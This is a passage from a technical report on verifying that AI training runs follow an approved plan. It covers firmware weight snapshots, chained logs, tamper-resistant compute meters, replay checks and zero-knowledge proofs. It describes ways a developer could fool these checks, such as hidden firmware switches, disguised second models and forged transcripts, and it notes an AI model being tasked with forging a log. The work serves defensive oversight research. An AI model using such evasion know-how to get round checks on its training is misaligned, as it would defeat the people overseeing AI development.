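The chip needs secure boot and rollback protection to keep it running firmware that takes snapshots. Shavit notes that NVIDIA used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs. Even with both protections, a developer could delay installing the new firmware until just before an inspection, so the chip should attest to the update when it happens.

The firmware also needs access to the chip's main memory. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, each NVIDIA GPU reportedly has 10 to 40 small processors. Some of them run the GPU's management system, which can reach everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. The hardware needed to read the weights therefore probably exists already, but an outside laboratory would need the chipmaker to sign the logging firmware.

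Finally, the firmware needs to use the accelerator's own computing power to hash the weights quickly. Hashing one share would take 12.5 seconds at the 500 megabytes per second that Duddu and colleagues measured on an ordinary processor. If the cluster waited each time, the example run would lose almost six days. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for auditing fine-tuning that avoids a similar delay. The system divides the data into chunks, and the accelerator hashes them all in parallel and combines the results into one hash.

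Some older chips can't attest to their firmware. Shavit suggests permanently attaching each of these chips to a host processor that can, and having the host manage the logging.

### Estimated cost for the example plan

Shavit gives no figure for the time lost to snapshots, so the estimate below is this report's own. It assumes that the whole cluster waits while one chip copies its share to the host, that no two pauses overlap, and that hashing adds no further delay.

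fraction of time lost = (chips × snapshots per chip per day × share size) / (transfer rate × 86,400 seconds)

At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, the cluster takes about 41,000 snapshots in 50 days. The transfer rates are rounded from Yin and Wang's measurements on an H200.

| | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer rate | 55 GB per second | 10 GB per second |
| Pause for each snapshot | 0.11 seconds | 0.63 seconds |
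| Total pause in 50 days | 1.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Fraction of time lost | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Fraction lost if the firmware copies all 80 GB of memory | 1.4% | 7.6% |

Shavit expects developers to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one, but the total overhead also includes storage and repeating parts of the training. The copies of the weights in the example would fill 256 terabytes, about ten times the size of the training data.

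The loss grows with the size of the cluster because every chip waits for every snapshot. With 100,000 accelerators and the same share size, the loss would be 1.3% in normal mode and 7.2% in confidential mode. The reviewer could reduce it by setting a lower snapshot rate per chip, since a larger cluster has more chips to take snapshots.

A better design might nearly eliminate the pause. If the chip had 6.25 gigabytes of memory to spare, the firmware could copy the weights there in about 4 milliseconds, then hash the copy and send it to the host while training continued. The firmware would have to keep the developer's program from changing the copy in the meantime.

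### Finding the weights in memory

The lower estimates depend on the firmware copying the right 6.25 gigabytes. A dishonest developer could keep the approved model's weights in the part of memory it had declared and train a forbidden model in the rest, so that every snapshot would match the approved plan.

Shavit suggests either analyzing the compiled code afterwards or having a trusted server sign it beforehand. Both require someone to work out how the program uses memory. This might be easier if standard programming tools such as PyTorch were changed to assign memory more predictably. Copying all 80 gigabytes would capture both models, but it would take more time and storage, and the reviewer would still have to recognize the second model among the other numbers.

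The firmware could also check whether the declared weights change as they should. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list changes to values in memory as a possible way to distinguish training from other work. They rate its feasibility as medium and expect it to take up to three years to develop. The developer could pass this check by repeatedly replacing the declared weights with ones saved from a real run of the approved plan, but would need enough compute for both that run and the forbidden one.

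### Scientific computing and small users

The developer might say that some of its accelerators were running a climate model, so their memory contained temperatures and wind speeds and there were no weights to copy. If the reviewer accepted this without checking, the developer could describe any forbidden training run as climate research.

Shavit suggests having every chip save occasional snapshots of its memory and code, whatever it is running, and later working out which snapshots came from large training runs. Alternatively, the tools that compile scientific programs could sign their output so the firmware would recognize it. Chips that only run a finished model are easier to check because the firmware can save that model's weights in the usual way.

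Automatic classification might also help. Rahman and Tajdari tested a classifier on GPU readings that included 65 runs of scientific programs. It mislabeled about 3% of the 30-second non-training periods as training. If these errors were evenly spread, a chip running a climate model all day would set off about 88 false alarms, so a reviewer would need to look at longer periods before drawing a conclusion. Like snapshots, this method depends on protected firmware to report the readings accurately.

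Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, uses an external coil to measure the current a chip draws, which avoids relying on the chip's own readings. The permitted work in that test included only idling and running finished models, so the results don't show how well the method would handle scientific programs.

A share from a student's experiment looks much like one from a large run, so a reviewer can't tell them apart without a matching transcript. The student would therefore need to keep the same kind of records as a large company. To avoid this, Shavit would like to exempt some chips used for education and small-scale research, and expects that some will have to be exempt until reviewers can reliably recognize large-scale training.

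Exempting many chips can leave a large gap in logging. At the 40% utilization in the example plan, 800 exempt H100s could do 10²⁵ operations in a year, reaching the EU's threshold. To prevent this, a regulator could require exempt chips to stay in small groups, with only slow connections between groups. Scher and Thiergart discuss groups of 128 chips, which could do about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. They think ordinary networking equipment could enforce such limits within one or two years, but warn that new methods of training over slow connections may make the limits ineffective.

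### If the chipmaker helps the developer

The chipmaker writes the firmware, so it could add a hidden way to turn snapshots off. For example, the firmware might skip them whenever a secret number appeared in memory. Attestation would not reveal this, since the firmware's hash would match the reference value the chipmaker supplied. The risk matters most when a company trains models on its own chips, as Google does.

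An outside laboratory could look for such a feature in the source code. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also describes parts from other manufacturers that might take the snapshots. Some network cards can read an accelerator's memory directly, and a data center can often replace the usual card with another company's. But the accelerator still answers the card's requests, and a dishonest chipmaker could design it to return false data. NVIDIA's confidential mode also blocked such reads when that paper came out in 2025.

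Memory chips may eventually offer a more independent source. Samsung and other memory makers are trying to add processors to the high-bandwidth memory used in accelerators. These processors could copy the weights without sending a request through the accelerator. The reviewer would then have to trust the memory maker, which is less likely to have a stake in the developer's model.

### What has been built since 2023

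No chipmaker or laboratory appears to have publicly demonstrated Shavit's firmware design as of December 2026. In April, Ansari classed it as technically plausible but without a working prototype. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists snapshots as an option, but the only prototype it mentions measures power use. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that logging weights on the chip would take one to five years to develop. They thought it was probably worth trying on existing chips, even without stronger security.

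Researchers have made more progress with software that logs weights. Liu and Sharma's system records compressed fingerprints of the weights before and after every training step. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a method in which the trainer hashes saved weights throughout the run. After the hashes are final, a newly generated random number determines which parts of the run a checker will repeat. The saves can follow a known schedule because the trainer must commit to all of them before learning which ones the checker will test.

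Like a workload certificate, both systems fail to detect a second model that the developer trains with a different program. Snapshots taken by the chip's firmware could detect it if the firmware copied the right part of memory.

NVIDIA is well placed to build such firmware because it already signs its GPUs' firmware and runs Fleet Intelligence. But it did not mention logging weights when it announced wider use of that service in November.

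## Counting training steps and operations

The example plan gives the size of the run both as 720,000 training steps and as 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The first figure is a claim about software and the second is a claim about hardware. A step is one pass through a loop in the developer's training program, which determines where each pass starts and ends. An operation is a multiplication or addition that the chips carry out, whatever the program is for.

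The plan also implies how many operations each step should take, since a step processes 16.4 million tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹ parameters) × (1.64 × 10⁷ tokens) ≈ 2.0 × 10¹⁹ operations

A reviewer needs both the step count and the operation count to detect extra work. Suppose the log lists 720,000 steps but the chips did 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, about 20% more than planned for that many steps. Either each step took more work than planned, or the chips also did something else.

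Both counts can match the plan even when the developer has broken it. Suppose the developer trains the approved model for 500,000 steps, then starts a second model of the same size from new random weights and trains it on forbidden data for 220,000 steps. The program has run 720,000 steps and the chips have done 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. To rule this out, the reviewer needs evidence that step 500,001 started from the weights that step 500,000 produced.

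### A chained log

A chained log has one entry per step. Each entry contains hashes of the previous entry, the data batch, and the weights before and after the step. The table shows how the example run's log might begin, with invented hashes. The first weights, with hash c6a8, are the ones the developer submitted to the reviewer.

| Step | Previous entry | Data batch | Weights before | Weights after |
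|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 5f3a | c6a8 | 19e4 |
| 2 | b802 | 08cc | 19e4 | d371 |
| 3 | 4e9f | a61b | d371 | 60bd |

As with the two certificates, the weights before each step must match the weights after the previous one. If the developer switched to a second model, the entry for step 500,001 would start with weights that no earlier step had produced. Deleting an entry would also cause a mismatch. The reviewer can compare the batches with the approved dataset. The last entry should end with e05d, the hash of the finished model.

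A chained log can be consistent and still false. The developer could train step 3 on a forbidden batch and enter a61b in the log. The weight hashes would still form a chain, because 60bd is the hash of whatever weights the step produced. To catch this, someone has to repeat the step with batch a61b and compare the weights, or trusted software has to hash each batch as the training program receives it.

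Hashing all the weights at every step would also take too long on an ordinary processor, which needs 12.5 seconds to hash one accelerator's share, while the step takes only 6 seconds.

### How Training Witnesses records a step

Liu and Sharma avoid this delay with their compressed fingerprints of the weights. They designed their software for readers of research papers, who can rarely afford to check a large training run by repeating it.

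To make the fingerprint, the software multiplies each matrix of weights *W* by a fixed, much narrower matrix *Q*, then hashes the result.

fingerprint = *H*(*WQ*)

If a row of *W* has 4,096 weights and *Q* has 41 columns, the product has only 41 numbers for that row, about 1% as much to hash. Many different rows would give the same 41 numbers, but Liu and Sharma prove, assuming exact arithmetic, that any change the fingerprint misses must alter at least 42 weights in the row, one more than the number of columns. The more weights a change alters, the easier it is to find by recalculating a few weights chosen at random.

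The log reveals *Q*, so an attacker could try to use it to change the model without changing the fingerprint. Liu and Sharma tried this on a model with 100 million parameters, altering its responses to chosen text. The fingerprint exposed every attempt they report.

Each entry also contains a hash of the optimizer state, the running averages that many training methods keep for the weights. Without this hash, a developer could alter these averages to influence later steps without changing the weights directly.

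The software hashes each batch as a whole and also hashes every overlapping passage of a fixed length. A reviewer with a copy of a forbidden document can use the passage hashes to search the log for it. This search finds only exact matches, so a developer could evade it by changing a word in every passage. The search also requires about one hash per token. At eight bytes each, the example run's hashes would take up about 94 terabytes, four times the size of the dataset.

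The first entry identifies the code for a training step. The software obtains a compiled version from PyTorch or JAX, two common AI programming tools, and records its hash and size. The size matters because an unusually large program could contain hidden training data. During the run, the software uses this code to repeat a random sample of steps, which was 1% of all steps in the main tests.

The software signs each entry with a key it uses only once. It then derives the next key from the old one by a calculation that nobody can feasibly reverse. Someone who stole the key for step 400,000 could forge later entries but could not use it to re-sign earlier ones.

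### Tests of up to 2 billion parameters

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. They split the largest across two H100 GPUs, where logging multiplied run time by at most 1.19 and memory use by at most 1.11. If the same factors applied to the example run, it would take up to 59.5 days instead of 50, and an accelerator that normally used 70 of its 80 gigabytes could need almost 78.

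Copying the optimizer state to the host and waiting for the software to write the log took most of the extra time. In a short comparison on the same hardware, a 100-million-parameter model had exactly the same training results with and without logging.

These figures are encouraging for small and medium-sized runs, but the example model is 100 times larger and uses 8,192 accelerators. The main measurements also covered only 100 million tokens, about as many as the example cluster processes in six steps, so they provide little evidence of how the system would handle weeks of training and frequent hardware failures.

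### What the signatures depend on

Liu and Sharma's mathematical proofs assume that the signing software has secure attestation. One way to provide it is a zkVM, which produces a proof that a program ran correctly. For speed, their practical version relies instead on an obfuscated (scrambled) signing program that runs on the developer's own machine.

The signing software also shares a Python environment with the developer's code. It checks whether anyone has altered the functions it uses, but Liu and Sharma call this protection "best-effort".

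They tested the package's security with an AI model, Kimi K3, rather than a full professional audit. They gave Kimi K3 the package and told it to produce a valid log for a model trained on undeclared data, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. This result is weak evidence for a conformity check, because a large AI company could assign its own engineers and a stronger model to the problem for months.

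A chip's root of trust could replace the scrambled program as the basis for the signatures. The signing software would run in a confidential virtual machine, separate from the developer's code, and the processor's attestation report would include the software's first public key. To forge the log's signatures, a developer would then have to defeat the processor's protections. The GPUs would need attestation too, because they calculate the fingerprints. Liu and Sharma did not test this arrangement.

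### Counters already on the chip

Operations are easier to count in hardware than training steps because the chip can count them without identifying the program they belong to. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, the H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use, and traffic over its NVLink and PCIe connections.

Engineers use such counters to find out why a program is slow. They read a counter before and after a piece of code and compare the two numbers. The result is unsigned, which doesn't matter because engineers have no reason to falsify measurements for their own use.

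A reviewer needs a chip-signed count that continues from power-on to the end of the run and that the developer cannot pause or reset. Today's counters send their readings through firmware interfaces to a host the developer controls. Confidential mode also disables NVIDIA's detailed profiling tools.

### Three designs for a tamper-resistant meter

Ansari compares three ways to build a more trustworthy meter. The cheapest is to adapt the existing counters. Another, described in Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), is to spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. The third is to use the separate guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose.

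| Design | How it would track work | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing counters | Firmware reads counts the chip already keeps | Uses circuits already on sale | Least resistant to a dishonest operator |
| Security blocks | Each block deducts its operations from an allowance | An attacker must defeat most of the blocks | The blocks lie across the chip with no shared enclosure |
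| Guarantee processor | A sealed processor monitors the accelerator | One small unit is easier to protect | A single failure could defeat it, and the effect on speed is unknown |

Petrie designed the security blocks to stop people from using stolen or smuggled chips. Each block has an allowance of operations, which starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid license and falls by one with each operation. The block stops when its allowance is zero, and the chip stops working correctly because each block handles a small but essential task, such as directing data around the chip. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

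This design would limit a training run better than it would record one. A block loses its allowance when the power goes off. The main version also stores no private key on the chip, so an attacker has none to steal, but the block can't sign a count. A regulator could use its own list of licenses as an upper limit on the work done. However, a block that directs data would count pieces of data, and someone would have to convert that count into arithmetic operations.

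Ansari suggests using existing counters for near-term domestic regulation, where computing providers cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements. The counters would suit a developer that rents its chips, because the cloud company could collect the readings. If the developer owns its data center, the reviewer would at least need attested firmware that reads and signs the counters.

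### How a guarantee processor would count operations

Petrie and colleagues call their proposal FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee". Part II of the proposal, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), gives the engineering details.

The guarantee processor shares a sealed enclosure with the accelerator and its memory. A fine conducting mesh could run through the walls, with a sensor that measures its resistance. Drilling through the mesh would change the resistance and cause the system to delete the secret keys. A battery would keep the sensor working during a power cut. The system could also destroy the accelerator, but Petrie and Aarne think visible evidence of tampering is enough if the purpose is only to verify past work. Cooling complicates the design because the enclosure has to let out the heat from the accelerator, which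 is up to 1,200 watts for an NVIDIA B200.

In the most robust version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor or a buffer it can read. A modified network card could do this, but in the example's H100 servers it would miss the traffic that GPUs exchange directly over NVLink. Sealing all eight GPUs in one enclosure would avoid the problem by treating the server as a single unit, but engineers would have to open the enclosure to replace one failed GPU.

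The processors would count a run's operations as follows:

1. Every accelerator turns off and on again, which clears its memory.
2. Each guarantee processor creates a new identifier for the session and sets its count to zero. It then tracks the accelerator's operations, for example by reading the performance counters.
3. When an accelerator sends a result to another, its guarantee processor attaches a list of every accelerator that may have contributed and the latest known count for each.
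4. The receiving processor adds any new accelerators to its own list. If an accelerator is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
5. When the finished model leaves the cluster, a guarantee processor signs the list. Adding up the entries gives the total.

The separate entries prevent the processors from counting the same work twice. Suppose two accelerators each do one unit of work per step, then exchange results. If each processor kept only a running total and added the other's total to its own, both totals would be 2 after the first step, 6 after the second and 14 after the third. After 40 steps, each would exceed 2 trillion, although the accelerators had done only 80 units of work. With separate entries, both lists would show 40 units for accelerator A and 40 for accelerator B.

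Petrie and Aarne allow 28 bytes for each accelerator's identifier and count, so the example cluster's list would take up only about 230 kilobytes.

The total includes all work that could have influenced the model, whether or not it did. If an accelerator ran an unrelated program earlier in the session, the count it passes on would include that work. The total can also be too low, because it leaves out work whose results never reach another accelerator. Petrie and Aarne give the example of failed attempts to generate training text, which the developer throws away.

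To stop a developer from passing off the results of outside work as training data, the guarantee processors would hash all incoming data and add the hashes to the list. An auditor could then check that people had written the data, or check only that it had existed for some time. Petrie and Aarne consider a limit of 10²⁶ operations with a three-month delay on incoming data. A developer who tried to reach 10²⁷ operations by passing the model through ten successive runs would need at least 30 months.

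### Connecting operations to training steps

The total number of operations doesn't show which ones belonged to a training step. Petrie and Aarne's more ambitious plan is to log the operations themselves. The developer's software would declare each calculation or transfer (such as "multiply these two blocks of memory") as it happened, and the guarantee processor would check the result by repeating a random part of the calculation. A reviewer could then search the log for the sequence of operations that makes up a training step.

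Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator would produce about 10 kilobytes of log per second. The example cluster would produce 354 terabytes in 50 days, so software would have to analyze the log in pieces during the run. They expect that developing the language for these logs and the system for checking them would take about 20 person-years.

### Progress toward a working meter

The power-measuring prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention can help identify a workload but doesn't directly count operations. Ansari cites another team's finding that there were no functional prototypes for on-chip metering in general. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would then take another 4 years to become widespread.

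The tools had not reached routine use by late 2026. In a December 1 blog overview, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) disclaims expertise but describes the technical tools for verifying an international agreement as not yet ready to deploy. Liu and Sharma's software is further along than the guarantee processor in that it has already logged real training, but it counts steps and depends on scrambled code.

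### Why honest counts differ from the plan

An accurate meter would rarely show exactly 720,000 steps or 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, even if the developer followed the plan. The table shows how some ordinary events would affect the example run. All except the server failure on day 20 are new hypothetical cases.

| Event | Steps carried out | Steps leading to the final model | Change in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
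| A server fails, and the cluster repeats 100 steps | 720,100 | 720,000 | +0.01% |
| Training becomes unstable, and the developer discards 2,000 steps | 722,000 | 720,000 | +0.3% |
| The first 100,000 steps use half-sized batches | 770,000 | 770,000 | None |
| The software recalculates all intermediate results to save memory | 720,000 | 720,000 | +33% |
| The developer tests the model on 100 million tokens every 5,000 steps | 720,000 | 720,000 | +0.04% |

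The smaller batches add 50,000 steps because the run still has to process all 11.8 trillion tokens. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, so a reviewer who looked only at steps would see a 7% overrun where there was no extra training. Recalculation, by contrast, adds two operations per parameter for each token to the usual six, which brings the total to 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations without changing the number of steps.

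The definition of a step can cause an even larger difference. If a batch is too big for the available memory, the program may process it in several parts and update the weights only after the last one. With four parts per batch, firmware that counted each part as a step would report 2.88 million steps.

Discarded steps need closer attention because they can produce a second model. After the failure on day 20, the log would contain two entries for step 279,501, both starting from the weights saved after step 279,500. One branch would stop at step 279,600 and the other would lead to the finished model. A dishonest developer could claim that training had become unstable, train on forbidden data for 2,000 steps, save the result as a separate model, and return to the approved run. Those 2,000 steps would take only 3.3 hours. The reviewer therefore needs the data hashes and weights from the discarded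 branch as well as the reason for abandoning it.

Liu and Sharma's protocol rejects any run that the trainer aborts. Otherwise, a dishonest trainer could keep restarting until the random checks missed the false steps. In a 50-day run on 1,024 servers, though, this rule could make an honest developer start again after every serious fault. A more practical version could let the cluster resume from saved weights already in the log, with a new random number from the reviewer, as long as the developer kept the abandoned entries.

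A guarantee processor's total after a failure could also depend on whether the accelerators restarted. The total would include the 100 discarded steps if the accelerators stayed on, but not if they all restarted and loaded the saved weights with the list signed at step 279,500. The plan therefore has to state whether its limit covers all the work done or only the work behind the finished model. It should also set separate allowances for repeated steps, recalculation and tests, because a single 33% margin would allow another 240,000 training steps.

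## Testing the log by repeating parts of the training

A reviewer can check that a developer trained on the batches in its log by repeating some of the training. In a replay, the reviewer loads the weights recorded at one point in the run, trains on the batches listed in the log, and compares the result with the next recorded weights. The example developer saves the weights every 500 steps, so a reviewer could load the weights saved after step 279,500, train on the next 500 batches, and compare the result with the weights saved after step 280,000.

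Replaying a whole training run takes as much computing as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that routinely replayed whole runs would need as much computing for audits as all AI developers combined. Practical methods therefore replay only a small part of the run.

### Proof-of-Learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed replay partly to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief may have the final weights, but only the party that trained the model should have the intermediate weights. That party keeps a training transcript containing the settings, the order of the data, and the weights saved every *k* steps.

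The checker first confirms that the starting weights look random or come with a transcript of their own. It then measures how far the weights moved between each saved copy and the next, and replays the largest moves from each pass through the data. Honest updates tend to be small, so a forger's shortcuts are most likely to show up among the large ones. A replayed segment passes if

d(W′, W) ≤ δ

Here *W* is the recorded weights, *W′* is the weights the replay produced, *d* measures the distance between them, and δ is the largest distance the checker will accept. The checker needs some tolerance because two honest runs rarely give exactly the same numbers. Jia and colleagues suggest setting δ to the average size of a few ordinary updates, and mention that a law could set the acceptable range.

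Later researchers produced false transcripts that passed this test.

### A harder requirement for regulators

The thief in an ownership dispute lacks the true transcript and wants to spend less than the training cost. In a conformity check, the developer knows the true transcript because it did the training, and it might pay for a second run's worth of computing to hide a forbidden run. Shavit therefore requires that even this developer be unable to replace the true transcript with one that lists different data or settings but still leads to the same weights. Nobody had a provably secure and efficient way to ensure this when Shavit wrote in 2023.

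A developer could falsely claim that the weights in a snapshot were the random starting weights, or disguise one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, Shavit proposes that every run start from weights that a public random number generator produces from a short seed, so that the reviewer can generate the same weights.

The reviewer also has an advantage because the developer must submit its transcript without knowing all the tests it will face. Shavit suggests keeping some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

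### Tying a transcript to its data

Choi and colleagues make the seed depend on the training data. The developer hashes every document, combines the hashes with a number it chooses, and hashes the result. This final hash is the seed for both the starting weights and the order of the documents, so changing one character in one document changes both.

A data-dependent seed makes a known kind of forgery much harder. A forger who knows the current weights can design documents that push the model toward a chosen result. With the seed, the forger has to finish the documents before learning the starting weights or the order in which the model will see the data.

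Choi and colleagues also found a way to test saved weights without repeating any training. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. For any document,

memorization = average error on unseen documents − error on this document

In an honest run, memorization of a document jumps in the first weights saved after the model trains on it, then fades. Checking 1% of the documents is enough to see the pattern. This check and the check on data order together take about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training.

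Their main tests used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. They simulated four kinds of false transcript:

| False transcript | What the developer does | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jump, and the later model has no memory of the earlier data |
| Interpolation | Smooths that jump with invented weights between the two models | The invented weights lack the usual jump in memorization |
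| Added data | Trains on extra, undeclared documents | The weights move unusually far, and replay gives a different result |
| Omitted data | Skips some declared documents | Too many declared documents show little memorization |

Added data matters most when a plan forbids certain material, and it is the hardest of the four to catch. The memorization test cannot find a document that the checker does not know about. In the experiments, unusual movement in the weights showed the checker which segment to replay, but a developer could omit some declared data to bring the movement back to normal. Choi and colleagues accept that their method would miss modest additions in a few segments, including data that plants a backdoor (hidden behavior that a particular input triggers).

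### Why an honest replay may not match

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A GPU divides long sums among thousands of processing threads, and different GPU models divide them differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that training on three types of GPU produced different weights, even with the same software, random seed and repeatability settings. These differences grow as training continues. A reviewer who uses another type of GPU must allow for them, which again leaves room for small dishonest changes.

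One way to reduce the small differences between GPUs' results is to calculate with more digits than the model needs and round the results regularly. Rounding removes most of the differences, but two GPUs' results may fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If one gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore records which way it rounded any value near a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way.

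With this method, Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on all three GPU types for an image model with 23 million parameters and a GPT-2 model with 117 million. In the example run, which uses 16-bit numbers, the developer would have to calculate in 32 bits, which is much slower on accelerators.

Exact matches also make disputes easier to settle. In their scheme, an auditor repeats the whole run and saves hashes at the same points as the developer. If the final hashes differ, the two sides compare hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. Finding the first difference among the example's 1,440 saved sets of weights would take about 11 comparisons. A judge could then replay only the disputed 500 steps.

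By 2026, researchers could repeat much larger training jobs exactly. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports replaying all 2,100 tested fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model with 1 billion parameters and reports that anyone can repeat every step of its training exactly on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs or Apple chips. However, its main matrix calculations ran several times slower than the standard versions.

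Making a run repeatable on the same type of chip slows training less, but it still has an effect. *DASH* (2026) reports a loss of speed of up to 37.9% for attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. Its improved scheduling made the slowest part of that calculation up to 1.28 times faster. *Hawkeye* (2026) instead tries to reproduce the GPU's own rounding and order of addition, so that the developer can train as usual.

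### How many steps to replay

Suppose the reviewer can match steps exactly and replays each one with probability 0.001. In the example, that comes to about 720 of the 720,000 steps, or 0.1% of the run. If the developer falsified 3,000 steps, the chance that all of them escape is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The reviewer therefore has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The same test is very weak against a small number of false steps:

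| False steps | Chance of catching at least one with 720 replays | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 95% | 720 |
| 300 | 26% | 7,200 |
| 10 | 1% | 186,000 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 684,000 |

Ten steps take the example cluster one minute, but they process 164 million tokens, enough to train a backdoor into the model. The developer could also use a single false step to replace the approved model with one it had trained elsewhere for months. Random replay would almost certainly miss the switch, so the reviewer should also replay the segments in which the weights changed most, as Jia and colleagues do.

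As in *SciCheck*, Liu and Sharma's software records each step's result before deciding whether to repeat the step. With 1% of steps repeated, it caught almost every attempt to add, remove or replace enough data to affect a model, and the detection rates closely matched the theory. But the simulated cheating was spread evenly over the run, which is the easiest pattern for random checks to catch.

Repeating a step can also miss a change. Liu and Sharma's software compares the fingerprint of the weights, the full optimizer state, and one weight chosen at random. Training on different data would normally alter the optimizer state, so the check should detect it. But if a developer edited the weights directly and left the fingerprint unchanged, the software would detect the edit only if it happened to choose an altered weight. With 42 altered weights in a model of 2 billion, the chance is about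 one in 48 million. The guaranteed chance of detecting a change at each repeated step can therefore be far below 1%.

Replaying a single step also requires the weights and optimizer state from just before it. Liu and Sharma's software still has them because it decides immediately whether to select a step. A reviewer who chose 720 random steps after the example run ended would have to start from the last weights saved before each one, and would run about 150,000 steps in total, a fifth of the whole run.

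Replaying whole 500-step segments avoids the extra work, but the chance of catching false steps then depends on how they are distributed. If the 3,000 false steps were evenly spread, every segment would contain some, and one replay would expose the developer. If they came in one block, they would fill only six of the 1,440 segments, and replaying two random segments would have less than a 1% chance of finding them. It would be better for the reviewer to announce each randomly chosen step within minutes of it running, and for the developer to save the data needed to replay it.

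### A cluster both sides trust

Replay requires the weights, data and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Liu and Sharma keep them on the developer's own machine by replaying steps there, but the reviewer then has to trust the software running on it. Shavit proposes a small separate cluster that the developer and reviewer both trust. It has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage, so it cannot leak what it receives. A trusted third party could run it, or the two could oversee it together.

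The procedure would work like this:

1. The developer gives the reviewer hashes of the settings, batches and saved weights, but keeps the originals.
2. The reviewer chooses segments to test. To help with the choice, the developer may also reveal how far the weights moved in each segment.
3. The developer loads the originals for those segments into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes.
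4. The cluster replays the training and compares the result with the recorded weights, or with a snapshot from one of the chips.
5. The reviewer learns only whether the segment passed. A failure leads to an investigation.

The same cluster could search the data for forbidden material or test the finished model's abilities, again without showing either to the reviewer.

The cluster would need at least 64 accelerators, or eight servers, to hold one copy of the example model. With 1/128 of the original computing power, each 6-second step would take about 13 minutes, and 720 steps would take 6.4 days. Reaching randomly chosen steps from the regular saves would require repeating 150,000 steps, which would take almost four years.

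The smaller cluster would also have to add numbers in the same order as the original 8,192 chips. *OPEN-1B* shows that this is possible in principle, since a single device can replay the exchanges between training chips one after another. Shavit suggests keeping a trusted cluster for each type of training chip, which could become expensive as developers adopt new hardware.

Choi and colleagues suggest using less of the reviewer's hardware by having the developer repeat a chosen segment on its own cluster and save the weights more often. The reviewer then tests one of the shorter pieces. In the example, repeating 500 steps would take the developer 50 minutes. If only one of those steps was false, though, the reviewer could still pick a piece that doesn't contain it.

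### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a trusted cluster. It lets a developer prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the numbers involved. The reviewer checks a short mathematical proof instead of repeating the work.

Proofs of this kind have been far too slow for large training runs. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step of the image model VGG-11 on 16 inputs. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself.

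The proof has to express every multiplication and addition as equations, and a training run contains an enormous number of them. The equations use exact whole-number arithmetic, while GPUs use rounded fractions. Earlier systems therefore converted the model to whole numbers and proved a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU had done.

Running the whole-number version of a model can take longer than generating the proof. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that proving one inference by Llama-2-70B took 13.9 hours, although the system proved only five of the calculation's 163 parts. Running the whole-number version took 13.5 of those hours.

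*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design that would prove samples of the GPU's actual arithmetic. Before the run, the developer publishes hashes of the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. During the run, the GPUs hash intermediate results, and devices on the network record hashes of the traffic between servers. The network records make it harder for the developer to invent consistent results for training that never took place.

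When the reviewer challenges a step, the developer repeats it on its own GPUs and feeds the intermediate results into a proof program. For each large multiplication, the program checks a random sample of the entries in the result. If it samples 4,605 entries, an error that affects at least 1% of all the entries has about one chance in 10²⁰ of going undetected. The final proof would be about 200 kilobytes.

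Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that training would take 2 to 10% longer, or 1 to 5 extra days for the example run. Most of the added time comes from making the GPUs' results exactly repeatable. The estimate leaves out a larger slowdown for models whose individual layers are split across several GPUs. Current settings for exact repetition reduce the bandwidth between those GPUs by 64 to 89%, and the design would need new software to avoid this.

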